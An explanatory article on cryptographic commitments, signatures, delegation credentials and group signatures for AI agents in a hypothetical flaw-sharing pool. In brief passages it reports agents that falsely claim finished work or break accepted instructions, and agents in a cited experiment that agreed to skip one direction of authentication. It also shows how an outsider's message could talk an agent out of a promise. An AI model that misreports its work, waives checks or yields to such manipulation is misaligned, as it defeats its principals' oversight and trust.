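# Cryptographic commitments and proofs of group membership among AI agents

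## Why would AI agents need cryptography to cooperate?

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions with some independence, such as sending messages or buying data, on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal. Agents with different principals can rarely read one another's code or instructions. Cryptography still lets them check that a message came from the holder of a certain key, that this holder belongs to a certain group, and that a value has not changed since it was fixed. Cooperation also requires the other agent to act as it promised, which none of these checks can guarantee by itself.

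Suppose several companies each run an agent that looks for security flaws in widely used software. The agents share reports of unpatched flaws through a pool. A report helps the other members protect their own systems, but it would help an attacker just as much. So every member promises not to publish a report before a fix exists, and the pool has to keep the reports away from outsiders.

Now take two members, A and B, and a single exchange between them. Each can share its reports, or it can only take, which means reading what the other sends and keeping its own findings back. The payoffs, A's first, are:

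| | B shares | B only takes |
|---|---|---|
| **A shares** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A only takes** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of a deal that both sides want but each does better by breaking. If B shares, A gets 3 for sharing and 5 for taking. If B only takes, A gets 0 for sharing and 1 for taking. Taking is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both take and get 1 each, although both prefer 3 each. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) points out, each player only has to know its own payoffs for this argument to work.

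Suppose A now writes to B, "I will share if you do." The message doesn't change the payoffs in the table. If B believes it and shares, A earns 5 by breaking its word, and B can work this out before it answers. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) makes the general point that better communication cannot help the players, because they already know everything about the game. A conditional commitment can help. If A can bind itself to share if and only if B shares, B can no longer earn 5 by taking. It gets 3 for sharing and 1 for taking, so it shares. The commitment has to be conditional, because if A bound itself to share no matter what, B would take and earn 5.

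Repeated exchanges can also give agents a reason to cooperate. A can share until B cheats once and never share with B again. With these payoffs, that threat is enough if the chance of another exchange is always at least one half, because B can then expect at least as much from sharing every time as from gaining 5 once and 1 in each later exchange. But the threat only works if A recognises B the next time. If B returns under a new name, A cannot connect it to the earlier cheating. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, observe that a deployer can easily create and destroy agents and run them remotely, and they expect such agents to receive little trust by default.

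An agent may also refuse to deal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a variant with this third move, which gives both players a payoff between those for mutual taking and mutual sharing. Taking is then no longer the best response to every move, because refusing is better against a taker. But mutual refusal is also stable, because neither agent gains by returning alone. Refusing protects an agent from cheats but doesn't help it identify them, which is the problem that proofs of membership address.

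All of this assumes agents that calculate, but agents built on language models also break promises for more mundane reasons. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines promises that an agent could never have kept because its deployment gave it no means of carrying them out. It also cites other work on agents that accept an instruction and then violate it, or claim to have finished work they have not. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models in a simulated workplace chat. Larger models and those that reason at length before answering dropped a promise when anyone directly told them they could, while smaller ones kept promises even after the person concerned had released them. The channels and replies were scripted, so the result may not carry over to real deployments. If it does, an outsider could get a member to drop its promise to the pool by writing, "You no longer need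 to hold that report back."

### How researchers came to ask for such devices

Political scientists had long explained some wars and failed bargains by the parties' inability to make binding commitments, and AI researchers adopted this explanation. Dafoe and colleagues listed commitment as one of four capacities that cooperation needs, along with understanding, communication and institutions. They sorted commitment devices into reputation, delegation to a trusted third party, contracts and hardware. They were interested in cryptographic protocols, trusted hardware and smart contracts because these can support conditional agreements without a central authority.

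Five years later, Hammond and colleagues listed problems with commitment and trust among seven factors that make groups of AI agents dangerous. They called for cryptographic tools to monitor agents without exposing private data, but warned that a device that makes promises credible can also make threats credible. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, argued that training agents to behave well is not enough, much as driving lessons do not replace traffic lights. They described systems outside the agents themselves, including ways to tie an agent to a legal person, certificates of an agent's properties, and commitment devices.

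*Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) lets language-model agents write and execute their own contracts. It argues that without credible commitments, agents miss good deals and may benefit from deception. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026) puts a checker between an agent and its tools that allows an operation only after a proof that it respects the contract. In program equilibrium, a more radical idea, each side submits a program that reads the other's source code. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) notes that early versions were brittle because they relied on exact matches of code.

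### What one agent may want to know of another

Before A sends B a report, A may want to know which key B holds, whether B belongs to the pool, what B has promised, and what B will do with the report. People use the word "trust" for all four, which causes a good deal of confusion because the evidence for each is different.

The key is the easiest to check. B signs a fresh message and A checks the digital signature, a string that only the holder of a private key can make for that message. A valid signature shows that somebody with the key took part, but not who that is or whether the same software is still using the key.

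Proving membership requires a third party, the pool's operator, to issue a credential. This is a signed statement such as "the holder of this key is a member". An agent that checks the credential relies on the operator's admission procedure as well as on the cryptography. If the operator admits anyone with an email address, malicious applicants can get valid credentials too.

B signs the promise "I will not publish this report before a fix exists." B cannot later deny having signed it, which matters if a court or arbitrator can enforce the promise, or if B would lose a deposit by breaking it.

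None of these can show A what B will do next. A signature on a promise is evidence only of what B has already done. To predict B's conduct, A needs either some view of the program that will act or a reason to think that B would lose more than it gains by breaking the promise. Even a view of the model may tell A little, because two instances of one model can behave differently. Chan and colleagues therefore distinguish a model from an agent instance, which is the model as it runs for one user with its own history, memory and tools. Cryptographers have worked for decades on protocols among parties that distrust each other, but Schroeder de Witt, Krawiecka and colleagues (2025), in *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, observe that autonomous agents, especially those that communicate in free-form language, fall outside the threats these protocols were designed for.

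### Two meanings of "commitment"

Game theorists and cryptographers use the word "commitment" for different things. A strategic commitment binds an actor's own future action. Hammond and colleagues define it as one that would be impossible to break or would leave the actor much worse off for breaking it, and it is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish "hard" devices, which remove an option, as an army does when it burns its boats, from "soft" ones, which change what the options are worth. A deposit is a soft device. Suppose each member of the pool deposits 3 and forfeits it for taking without sharing. The payoffs for taking without sharing then fall from 5 to 2 and from 1 to −2, so sharing is the better move whatever the other side does.

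A cryptographic commitment lets one party, A, fix a value now and reveal it to another party, B, later. It works like a note in a locked box, where A gives B the box first and the key later. Until B has the key, B cannot read the note (hiding) and A cannot change it (binding).

The term "binding" can mislead, because a commitment scheme prevents an agent from changing a message after committing to it but doesn't make the agent do what the message says. Agent A can commit to the sentence "I will share my reports on Friday", correctly reveal that sentence on Friday, and share nothing. The scheme also doesn't make the message true, since A can commit to a report of a flaw that does not exist.

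Sealed values are still useful to parties who distrust each other, the case they were first designed for. In *Coin Flipping by Telephone*, Blum (1981) imagined a divorced couple in different cities who want to toss a coin for the car. A and B could use the same method to decide who sends its report first. A picks 0 or 1 and sends it sealed, B announces 0 or 1, and A opens the seal. If the numbers match, A goes first. Neither can steer the result, because B chose without seeing A's number and A could not change it afterwards, though A can still refuse to open the seal. In the pool, a sealed report would also let A prove later that it had found a flaw by a certain date, without having shown anyone the report at the time.

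### Keys, hashes and infeasible computations

Most cryptographic guarantees are that an attack is computationally infeasible, meaning that every known method would take far too long to be practical. To try all 2¹²⁸ values of a 128-bit secret, a machine that makes a billion billion guesses a second would need around ten trillion years. The lecture slides *Commitment Schemes* (2010) state such guarantees with two numbers: no attacker that runs for at most time *t* succeeds with a probability above ε. For most schemes in use, this is an assumption supported by decades of failed attacks. Nobody has proved that faster attacks are impossible, and a large quantum computer would solve some of the underlying problems much faster.

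Points on an elliptic curve can be added to one another, and *xG* means the sum of *x* copies of the point *G*. Computing *xG* from *x* is quick even if *x* has 77 digits. The most important assumption here is that recovering *x* from *xG*, the discrete logarithm problem, is infeasible on a well-chosen curve. An agent can therefore create a key pair by picking a random *x* as its private key and publishing *Y* = *xG* as its public key.

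Encryption turns a message into ciphertext, which is unreadable without the right key. In symmetric encryption, both sides use the same secret key. In public-key encryption, anyone can encrypt a message with B's public key, but only B's private key can decrypt it, so A can send B a report over a channel that outsiders can read. Encryption does not control what B does with the report after decrypting it.

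A hash function turns an input of any length into a short string, often of 256 bits. It is collision-resistant if finding two inputs with the same output is infeasible. The short string can then represent the input, because a flaw report with even one letter changed would no longer match the original hash.

### Two ways to seal a value

The simplest commitment to a message *m* is *c* = hash(*m*, *r*), where *r* is a long random number called the salt. A sends *c* to B. To open the commitment, A reveals *m* and *r*, and B recomputes the hash and checks that it matches *c*. Collision resistance makes the commitment binding, because a second way to open *c* would be a collision, meaning two different inputs with the same hash.

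The salt is needed for hiding. Suppose A hashes only the name of the affected product, without salt, and there are a thousand candidates. B can hash all thousand names and quickly find the match. With the salt, B would also have to guess *r*. Collision resistance alone still doesn't guarantee hiding, because a collision-resistant function might leak, for example, the first bit of its input. The usual proof of hiding therefore treats the hash as if it were a perfectly random function.

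A hash is computed from bytes, so two files with the same meaning will have different hashes if they differ by a space or in the order of their fields. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) uses commitments for an agent's identity and its requests, and therefore requires one canonical encoding. Without it, two agents can disagree about what a valid commitment covers.

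The other scheme goes back to Pedersen's *Non-Interactive and Information-Theoretic Secure Verifiable Secret Sharing* (1991). Everyone agrees on two points *G* and *H* of a curve whose points form a group of prime size *q*. To commit to a number *v*, A picks a random *r* between 0 and *q* − 1 and publishes

*C* = *vG* + *rH*.

A opens *C* by revealing *v* and *r*. Until then, *C* hides *v* perfectly. Since *r* is random, *rH* is equally likely to be any point of the group, and so is *vG* + *rH*. For every other value *v′*, exactly one *r′* would have produced the same *C*, so *C* reveals nothing about *v*, even to someone with unlimited computing power.

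Binding is weaker. If A could open *C* both as (*v*, *r*) and as (*v′*, *r′*), then *vG* + *rH* = *v′G* + *r′H*, and rearranging gives

*H* = ((*v* − *v′*) / (*r′* − *r*)) *G*,

with the division done modulo *q*. A would have found the discrete logarithm of *H*, which is infeasible unless A knew it from the beginning. A toy group with *q* = 11 shows what happens if it did. Let *H* = 4*G*. A seals 3 with *r* = 5 and gets 3*G* + 20*G* = 23*G*. A can then claim to have sealed 7 with *r* = 4, because 7*G* + 16*G* is also 23*G*. So A must not choose *H* alone. The online textbook chapter *Commitment Schemes* recommends deriving *H* from a hash of some harmless public phrase, and points to the Scytl/SwissPost electronic voting system as a real case where someone could have used this trapdoor.

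No commitment scheme can be both perfectly hiding and perfectly binding. Perfect hiding requires that a commitment could open to any value, so a committer with unlimited computing power could find a second opening. If a commitment can open to only one value, an observer with the same power can find that value by trying them all. Pedersen's scheme is perfectly hiding, which suits commitments that outsiders may store for years.

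Unlike plain hashes, these commitments can also be added together to give a commitment to the sum of their values: *C*₁ + *C*₂ = (*v*₁ + *v*₂)*G* + (*r*₁ + *r*₂)*H*. If every member of the pool commits to the number of reports it contributed this month, the members can reveal the total without revealing the individual numbers.

### Zero-knowledge proofs and smart contracts

An agent often needs to prove something about a secret without revealing it. A zero-knowledge proof does this and has three defining properties. Completeness means an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means a prover cannot convince the verifier of a false statement, except with negligible probability. Zero knowledge means the verifier learns only that the statement is true.

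Schnorr's protocol, by which B proves that it knows the private key *x* behind *Y* = *xG*, is small enough to show all three:

1. B picks a random *k* and sends *K* = *kG*.
2. A replies with a random number *e*.
3. B answers with *s* = *k* + *ex*, and A checks that *sG* = *K* + *eY*.

An honest B always passes, because *sG* = *kG* + *exG*. If B could answer two different challenges *e* and *e′* for the same *K*, it could compute *x* as (*s* − *s′*) / (*e* − *e′*). A B that doesn't know *x* can therefore prepare for at most one challenge, and has to guess which one A will send. A learns nothing about *x*, provided it chooses *e* at random, because anyone can produce a conversation that looks just like a real one without knowing *x*, by picking *s* and *e* first and then setting *K* = *sG* − *eY*.

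Other proofs in this family can establish more complex statements, such as that a sealed severity score lies between 7 and 10. In *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI*, Gabbay (2026) proposes translating a whole policy into polynomial equations, so that an agent can attach to each action a proof that the action complies. The verifier then does not have to trust the agent or rely on rerunning its computation, but somebody still has to write the policy correctly.

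A smart contract is a program on a shared ledger that holds assets and releases them by fixed rules. Of all these tools, it comes closest to a strategic commitment. A can place a payment to B under a stated condition, and B can read the program before relying on it. Chan and colleagues think such contracts are more promising for agents in the short term than tools that rely on courts or social norms, since nobody knows how reliably a language model responds to a legal threat. Smart contracts are weaker when the condition depends on facts outside the ledger. A contract for the pool could hold every member's deposit of 3, but someone all members trust would have to enter whether a vendor has shipped a fix or which member leaked a report.

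## What does an agent's signature prove, and about whom?

A valid signature on B's promise to the pool shows that someone used B's private key on exactly that text. For this to hold, it must be infeasible to make such a signature without the key. Cryptographers state the requirement as a game between an attacker and a referee:

1. The referee creates a key pair and gives the attacker the public key.
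2. The attacker sends the referee any messages it likes and receives a valid signature on each. It can choose each message after seeing the signatures on the earlier ones.
3. The attacker presents a message that it never sent to the referee, together with a signature. It wins if the signature is valid.

A signature scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with realistic computing power has only a negligible chance of forging a signature on a new message, even after obtaining signatures on other messages of its choice. That is generous access to give an attacker, but agents come close to giving it in practice. B signs a fresh random message whenever a new contact wants proof that B holds its key, so an attacker can collect many signatures by posing as one new contact after another. If the scheme is unforgeable, those signatures don't help the attacker sign any other message.

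Some misuse doesn't count as forgery in this game. An old signature stays valid, so if B signed "I am sharing all my reports" in May, anyone who kept the message can present it in June, unless the text included a date or a fresh number. A signature the attacker gets by asking isn't a forgery either. An attacker could send B the text of a promise in place of a random message, and B would sign it. Protocols therefore add a label to the signed text that states its purpose, but a label doesn't help if someone persuades the agent to sign a real promise.

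### A signature in small numbers

Schnorr's protocol lets B prove to A that B knows its own private key, and a small change turns this proof into a signature. The arithmetic is easier to follow with whole numbers modulo 23 (only the remainder after division by 23 counts) than with points on a curve. Multiplication replaces adding points, so *xG* becomes 2ˣ. The powers of 2 modulo 23 repeat after 11 values (2, 4, 8, 16, 9, 18, 13, 3, 6, 12 and 1), so exponents work modulo 11.

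Let B's private key be *x* = 7. Its public key is *Y* = 2⁷ = 128, which leaves 13. The protocol then runs as before:

1. B picks the random number *k* = 4 and sends *K* = 2⁴ = 16.
2. A replies with the random challenge *e* = 3.
3. B answers with *s* = *k* + *ex* = 4 + 21 = 25, which is 3 modulo 11.

A checks that 2ˢ equals *K* · *Y*ᵉ. The left side is 2³, which is 8. On the right, 13³ leaves a remainder of 12, and 16 · 12 = 192 leaves a remainder of 8, so the two sides match. With numbers this small, anyone can find B's private key by listing the powers of 2 until 13 appears. It is the seventh, so the key is 7. In practice the list has around 2²⁵⁶ entries, too many to search.

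This conversation convinces A, but A can't use it to convince anyone else, because A could have made it up by choosing *s* and *e* first. For *s* = 5 and *e* = 2, for instance, *K* = 4 fits, because 2⁵ and 4 · 13² both leave remainder 9. An arbitrator who sees 4, 2 and 5 can't tell whether B took part.

To sign a message *m*, B computes the challenge itself, as *e* = hash(*K*, *m*), and publishes *K* and *s* as the signature. If the hash of 16 and B's promise is 3, the signature is (16, 3). Anyone can recompute *e* from *K* and *m* and repeat A's check at any time, without B. A's trick no longer works, because A has to fix *K* before it learns *e*. If A finds that *K* = 4 fits *e* = 2, it still needs the hash of 4 and the promise to be 2. With 11 possible values of *e*, A would succeed after a few attempts, but with 2²⁵⁶ it would not. For the same reason, the signature fails the check if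 anyone changes a word of the promise.

As with hash commitments, the usual security proof treats the hash as perfectly random. B needs a new secret *k* for every signature, because two signatures with the same *k* on different messages reveal the private key.

### What a signed promise gives

With B's signature, A can attribute the promise to B's key, detect any change to its wording, and prove both to a third party. Many agents in use today lack this third-party proof. According to industry figures cited in *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), only 21.9% of organisations treat their agents as having identities of their own, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys. An API key is a secret string that a program sends with its requests. The server also knows the string, so it could have written the requests itself, and its records prove little to an arbitrator. If ten agents share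 one key, even the server can't tell which of them made a promise.

A signature identifies a key, which is separate from the language model an agent is built on. Language models can't reliably compute signatures themselves. *AI Agents with Decentralized Identifiers and Verifiable Credentials* (Rodriguez Garzon, Vaziry and colleagues, 2025) describes agents that authenticate one another, whose models use separate tools to sign and check. Such an agent's signature therefore shows that a signing tool received a certain text. The model may have written that text after considering it, or copied it from someone else's message without considering it. The signature also doesn't establish which model the agent runs. Zhou (2026) points out in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* that a compromised agent with a valid certificate can run any model internally, sign the output, and pass every cryptographic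 check.

Copies make this worse, because B's operator can run many instances of the same agent with the same key. One instance may sign the promise on Monday, and another may receive the report on Tuesday with access to the key but no memory of the promise. A can still use the signature to hold B's principal to account, but only with evidence that connects the key to the principal.

### From principal to agent to sub-agent

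A public key is only a number, but A can connect it with a company through a certificate, a credential in which an issuer signs the statement that a certain key belongs to a certain name. If A doesn't know the issuer's key, another issuer can certify it, and so on up to a root key that A already trusts. A checks every signature along this certificate chain. If any issuer in the chain certifies the wrong party, A will accept a false name even though every signature is valid.

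Delegation uses the same structure to pass on permissions. Suppose company P belongs to the pool and runs agent A, and A hands part of its work to a sub-agent, A1. P signs a grant for A's key, and A signs a narrower one for A1's key:

| | P's grant to A | A's grant to A1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Scope** | read and submit reports on browsers | read reports on browsers |
| **Expiry** | 31 October | 10 October |
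| **Audience** | the pool's server | the pool's server |
| **Further delegation** | one level | none |

The audience is the service at which a grant is valid. Without it, A could use the same grant at any service that accepts P's signature. When A1 asks for a report, it presents both grants and signs the request with its own key. The server knows P's key from P's admission to the pool. It checks P's signature on the first grant, A's on the second, and A1's on the request. A1's signature shows that it has not just copied somebody else's grants. The server also checks that nobody has revoked either grant and that the second stays within the limits of the first on every line. If A1 asks to submit a report, the server refuses, although all the signatures are valid.

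Under this rule, which Otsuka and colleagues call scope attenuation, each step must narrow the permitted actions. Zhou applies it by comparing each grant with the one above it. The models that a sub-agent may use must be a subset of its parent's, its maximum number of requests may not exceed its parent's, and the number of further levels it may create must be strictly lower, so that chains end. But comparing one grant with the next does not limit total use. An agent allowed 100 requests an hour could appoint ten sub-agents with 100 each without breaking the rule. To prevent that, the server or another party has to add up what all of them use.

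As of April 2026, Otsuka and colleagues found no deployed standard for checking such chains over several steps. They judge that OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one app access to their calendar in another, handles a single step well. Newer proposals go further, and some are drafts for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many internet standards. The IETF draft *Agent Passport System* (2026) describes chains in which no step can widen the scope, spending, depth or time allowed by the previous one. It also reports separately whether a signature is valid, whether the signer had the authority to sign, and whether the signed statement is true. A verifier that merges these into a single result could accept an unauthorised or false statement.

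The company that operates an agent usually writes its instructions, and could change them after the user has agreed. The IETF draft *Delegation Receipt Protocol* (2026) has the user sign the delegation's scope and time window, along with a hash of the operator's instructions. Before the agent starts, this record goes into a log that nobody can rewrite. If the operator then substitutes other instructions, their hash won't match the signed one. Even if the instructions are unchanged, the agent may fail to follow them.

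### Who sent this request?

By 2026, agents used several protocols that addressed different parts of the identity problem. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had begun work but had not produced rules that developers could implement. Otsuka and colleagues report that NIST's cybersecurity centre published a concept paper with five focus areas but no implementation guidance, and that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation then launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026.

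Web Bot Auth is meant to help websites recognise automated visitors. Network addresses and self-reported names are unreliable for this because cloud customers share addresses and anyone can give a false name. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current IETF draft, proposes that the agent's provider publish its public keys at a web address, sign every request with a matching private key, and include that web address in the request. A site that has never dealt with the provider can then fetch the keys and check the signature.

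The protocol is meant to identify the agent's provider, but Meunier and Major themselves say that a valid signature proves only that a holder of a key published at that address signed the message. It does not show who operates the agent, whether the agent is benign, or whether anyone authorised the request. The protocol also does not authenticate users. If B's requests carry the address of a well-known AI company, the pool can connect them to that address, but it can't tell which customer B is working for or whether that customer agreed to anything.

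The signature may also cover little of the request. The draft requires the signer to include the times of creation and expiry, and either the site's name or the page's full address. If the signature covers only the site's name and these times, anyone who observes it can reuse it for a different page on that site, with different content, until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend a lifetime of up to 24 hours. The signature doesn't cover the request's content unless the signer adds a hash of it. They left the hash optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and have no content to protect. An agent that sends a promise in the body of a request should include the hash or sign the promise separately.

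In a message to the IETF's HTTP working group, Patton (2025) wrote that he and Jonathan Hoyland worried that these signatures might be insufficient for Web Bot Auth, and proposed binding them to the encrypted connection that carries them. A captured signature would then be useless on another connection. The September 2026 draft instead works only at the level of the HTTP message, so that a signature stays valid when intermediaries forward the request.

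The site must also record where it found each key. Suppose an attacker publishes a key at its own address and the site stores it. The attacker then signs a request with that key but names the address of a respected provider. If the site looks up only the key, it will accept the signature and credit the request to that provider. The provider cannot notice or stop this, because the site never contacts it. The draft therefore requires sites to look up the address and the key together.

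The protocol does let a site recognise the same party over time, because the address can stay the same while the keys behind it change. Cooperation through repeated exchanges depends on this recognition, but it works only for agents that want to be recognised. Meunier and Major acknowledge that an agent can abandon its address and set up another.

SPIFFE, a standard that companies use within their own computing infrastructure, identifies running programs. An issuing service checks properties of a process, such as its machine and its container (a program packaged with the files it needs), and gives it a short-lived certificate. Thousands of copies of an agent can each receive a certificate, so an operator can tell them apart. Otsuka and colleagues rate this as the most mature way to authenticate agents, but they stress that it authenticates the container and doesn't guarantee what the process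 inside will do next. Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues (2026) similarly note in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* that SPIFFE attests which node or container is running, but not which model weights. The certificate also remains valid and accurate if an attacker plants new instructions in a document that the agent reads.

### Who vouches for the agent?

Before contacting an unfamiliar agent, A may want a description of it. In the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google created, an agent publishes an agent card, a file that lists its skills, the addresses where others can reach it, and how they should authenticate themselves. *Card Signing*, part of the documentation for AG2, a framework for building agents, explains that someone who alters a card could send A's calls to another host, remove the requirement to authenticate, or advertise abilities that the agent lacks. If the card is signed, A can detect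 such changes by checking the signature, but both signing and checking are optional in AG2.

The publisher puts a card into canonical form before signing it. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, the verifier then fetches the public key from a location named in the signature's header. An attacker who replaces the whole card can therefore sign the new one with its own key and name its own location, and the signature will verify. For this reason, *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* tells verifiers to decide in advance which signers they accept and what to do when a key is revoked. With such a policy, A learns that an accepted signer published this description. The signature doesn't prove that the agent can do what the card claims or that it should have access to anything. Otsuka and colleagues note that A2A leaves decisions on identity and authorisation to other protocols. The IETF draft *Agent-SD-JWT*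 (2026) criticises cards for revealing every capability to anyone who asks, a problem that credentials with selective disclosure can solve.

An agent creates a decentralised identifier (DID) from its own public key, without asking any authority, and others can look up the current key in a public record, often a shared ledger. By signing a challenge, the agent proves that it controls the identifier, but this reveals very little about the agent itself. Ramil and colleagues' threat model assumes that attackers can register valid identifiers and copy models at negligible cost.

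The rest has to come from verifiable credentials, in which issuers sign claims about the identifier, such as "this agent belongs to the pool". In the design of Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues, a new agent receives a basic credential that states only that it is an agent, and only others in its organisation can check it. The agent then obtains a fuller credential from an issuer in that organisation and presents it to outsiders. An outsider relies on the ledger for the right keys and on the issuer for true claims. Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues don't resolve how the outsider should decide which issuers to trust, but they suggest that the European Union's lists of trusted issuers for people and companies could be adapted.

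Rodriguez Garzon and colleagues also tested their prototype with language models running the procedure. They used OpenAI models, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, in 100 runs per model for each of two ways of issuing credentials and 10 runs per model for authentication across organisations. Success rates varied widely, even between two versions with nearly identical instructions. In several cases the models misspelled or dropped parts of a credential when passing it along, so the signature check correctly failed. In a more serious failure, one agent failed to authenticate itself, but both agents agreed that authentication in one direction was enough and went on to issue a credential. Signatures couldn't prevent this because the verifier didn't insist on one. Newer models may make fewer such mistakes, but the researchers plan to have ordinary program code handle credentials and let the model decide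 only when to open a dialogue and what to share.

### What did the user allow?

When an agent tries to buy something, the merchant needs to know whether the user agreed to pay. AP2, a payment protocol that Google introduced, records this agreement in signed mandates. AP2's *Agent Authorization* assumes that even a well-behaved agent needs tighter limits than a human user, because its processes are nondeterministic. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* applies this view to purchases. A checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what it may pay for.

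Suppose B's principal wants B to buy a router for testing, for at most $200. If the principal is present, B assembles the purchase and the principal signs it. If the principal is absent, B needs an open mandate that the principal signed in advance. It contains the limits, B's public key and an expiry date, which should be as early as the task allows. B finds a router for $180, and the merchant signs the offer. B then signs a closed mandate that contains a hash of the offer, and sends it with the open mandate. The merchant and the payment companies check the signatures on both mandates and check that the purchase is within the limits. AP2 requires deterministic code for these checks, even if a language model handles the rest of the conversation.

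Together the mandates prove that someone with the user's credential approved certain limits, and that someone with B's key approved this purchase within them. That is much closer to proof of consent than anything in Web Bot Auth. However, AP2 also lets verifiers accept a signature from an agent provider on a list of trusted providers in place of the user's own. They then rely on the provider's claim that the user consented. B also drafts the mandate from its own understanding of what the user wants, and the user can catch a misunderstanding only by reading the text before signing. The approval screen must therefore be free of any language model that could misstate the text.

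The signatures alone don't stop B from using one open mandate twice. AP2 forbids an agent to present another open mandate until it has received a rejection of the previous one, but a merchant who sees a valid mandate for the first time can't tell from it whether B has shown it elsewhere. The payment companies can detect reuse more easily.

A payment mandate identifies the purchase by the hash of the merchant's signed offer. To prevent someone from guessing the offer and checking the guess against the hash, AP2 requires the merchant to use a signature scheme that gives a different result each time. The randomness in the signature acts as a salt.

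If the parties later disagree, they can combine the mandates with the signed receipts to reconstruct what each of them saw. UCP's *AP2 Mandates* fits the mandates into a wider shopping protocol. In that protocol, the signature on the checkout mandate also covers the merchant's signature on the offer, so neither side can later substitute other terms. AP2 does not specify how to resolve the dispute. It also does not cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, and Web Bot Auth does not cover delegation at all. If B handed the purchase to a sub-agent, the merchant would need a further agreement on how to check that step.

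### When an agent's tools change

An agent's certificate can remain valid while the agent changes a great deal. Many agents now find and add tools as they work. Zhou describes an agent certified to write code and run tests that adds a web browser from a plug-in marketplace. Its certificate stays the same, although the agent can now send data to any website. The pool's operator might have admitted such an agent because it then had no way to publish anything.

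Zhou proposes to bind the agent's certificate to its tools. The issuer lists each tool with its version, its permissions and a hash of its code, puts the list into canonical form, and includes a hash of the whole list in the certificate. Whenever the agent asks for access, the verifier hashes the current list and compares the result with the hash in the certificate. If any tool is new, missing or different, the hashes don't match and the verifier refuses access. The agent then needs a new certificate, which a person or an organisation must approve. The hash excludes conversation history and user preferences because they change with every exchange.

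Checking such a certificate takes about 97 microseconds in the basic version and 13.8 milliseconds in a version that uses an anonymous credential to hide the tool list from the verifier. Zhou reports that the full system, which also includes audit records and checks on the model's output, caught all seven attacks and raised no false alarms in tests with chains of 5 to 20 agents. Zhou chose the attacks, so the tests give little evidence of how the system would fare against an attacker who knows the design.

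The check is reliable only if the verifier receives an accurate list of the agent's tools. If the agent's own host reports the tools, a dishonest host can report the certified list and keep another tool ready. Hiding a tool is harder when a gateway handles all of the agent's tool calls. Closed-source tools are also difficult to cover, because outsiders can't hash code they don't have. Zhou instead hashes their public description (name, version and interface), so the supplier could change what such a tool does without changing the hash.

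The binding is also inconvenient for an agent that chooses its tools as it goes, because it would need fresh approval each time. A principal who receives dozens of such requests a day may start to approve them unread. The binding suits agents with a small, stable set of tools, as members of the pool might have. Even for these agents, it limits only which tools they can use. If B's certified tools include email, B can send an unpatched report to an outsider without invalidating its certificate.

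## How can an agent prove membership, or one fact about itself, and hide the rest?

An agent that signs with its own key identifies itself to everyone who checks the signature, which can do harm. If B submits a report about a flaw in a certain database, the other members can guess that B's principal runs that database and is still vulnerable. B can instead prove only that some member of the pool wrote the report, using a group signature, a ring signature, or a zero-knowledge proof that its key is on a published list. These methods differ mainly in who controls membership and whether anyone can later find out who signed.

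### Group signatures

In a group signature scheme, which Chaum and van Heyst introduced in 1991, any member can sign for the group, and outsiders can check that some member did. In a dispute, a designated party can identify the signer. Early formal models had one fully trusted manager for everything. *Foundations of Group Signatures* (Bellare, Shi and Zhang, 2004) covered groups that members can join over time, and split the manager's job between an issuer, who admits members, and an opener, who identifies signers.

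Boneh, Boyen and Shacham (2004), in *Short Group Signatures*, gave a compact scheme that also led to a widely studied kind of anonymous credential. Its main steps fit into the small numbers used for Schnorr's protocol, where results count modulo 23 and exponents modulo 11:

1. **Join.** The issuer has a secret number γ. To admit B, it picks a number *x* and computes *W* = 2^(1/(γ + *x*)). With γ = 3 and *x* = 4 the exponent is 1/7, which is 8 modulo 11 because 7 · 8 = 56 leaves 1. So *W* is 2⁸, which leaves 3, and B's membership key is the pair (3, 4). Raising *W* to the power γ + *x* gives 2 again, and in a group of realistic size only someone who knows γ can make new pairs with this property.
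2. **Sign.** B encrypts *W* so that only the opener can read it. It adds a zero-knowledge proof that the ciphertext contains the *W* of a valid pair and that B knows the matching *x*. As in a Schnorr signature, B computes the challenge by hashing the message along with the rest, so the proof fits only that message.
3. **Verify.** Anyone can check the proof with the group's public key. The check shows that the encrypted value belongs to a member, without showing which one.
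4. **Open.** The opener decrypts *W* and looks it up in the list of members.

B's signatures look unrelated because the encryption is random. Suppose the opener's private key is 5, so its public key is 2⁵ = 9 modulo 23. To encrypt its identifying value, 3, B picks a random number, which also happens to be 3, and sends the pair (2³, 3 · 9³), which is (8, 2) modulo 23. For its next signature, B picks 6 and sends (18, 9). The opener raises 8 to its private key, gets 16, and divides 2 by 16 modulo 23 to get 3. The second pair also gives 3, so both signatures are B's. Boneh and colleagues use a slightly longer ciphertext because this simple one is insecure on some of the curves that suit the scheme.

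Their signatures were 192 bytes long, compared with 128 for an ordinary RSA signature of similar strength, and both would be longer at today's security levels. One intended use was in cars that broadcast a warning when they brake hard. Other cars must be able to verify that the warning comes from a real car, but nobody should be able to track a car by its signatures.

A group signature should guarantee anonymity, traceability and non-frameability. Anonymity means that an attacker who picks two members and receives a signature from one of them can do no better than guess which one signed. This doesn't protect members from the opener, so *Sponsored Group Signature and its Application to Privacy-preserving Guest Access* (2026) assumes that its manager, who can open any signature, will preserve anonymity. The pool could reduce this risk by splitting the opening key among several parties who must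 act together.

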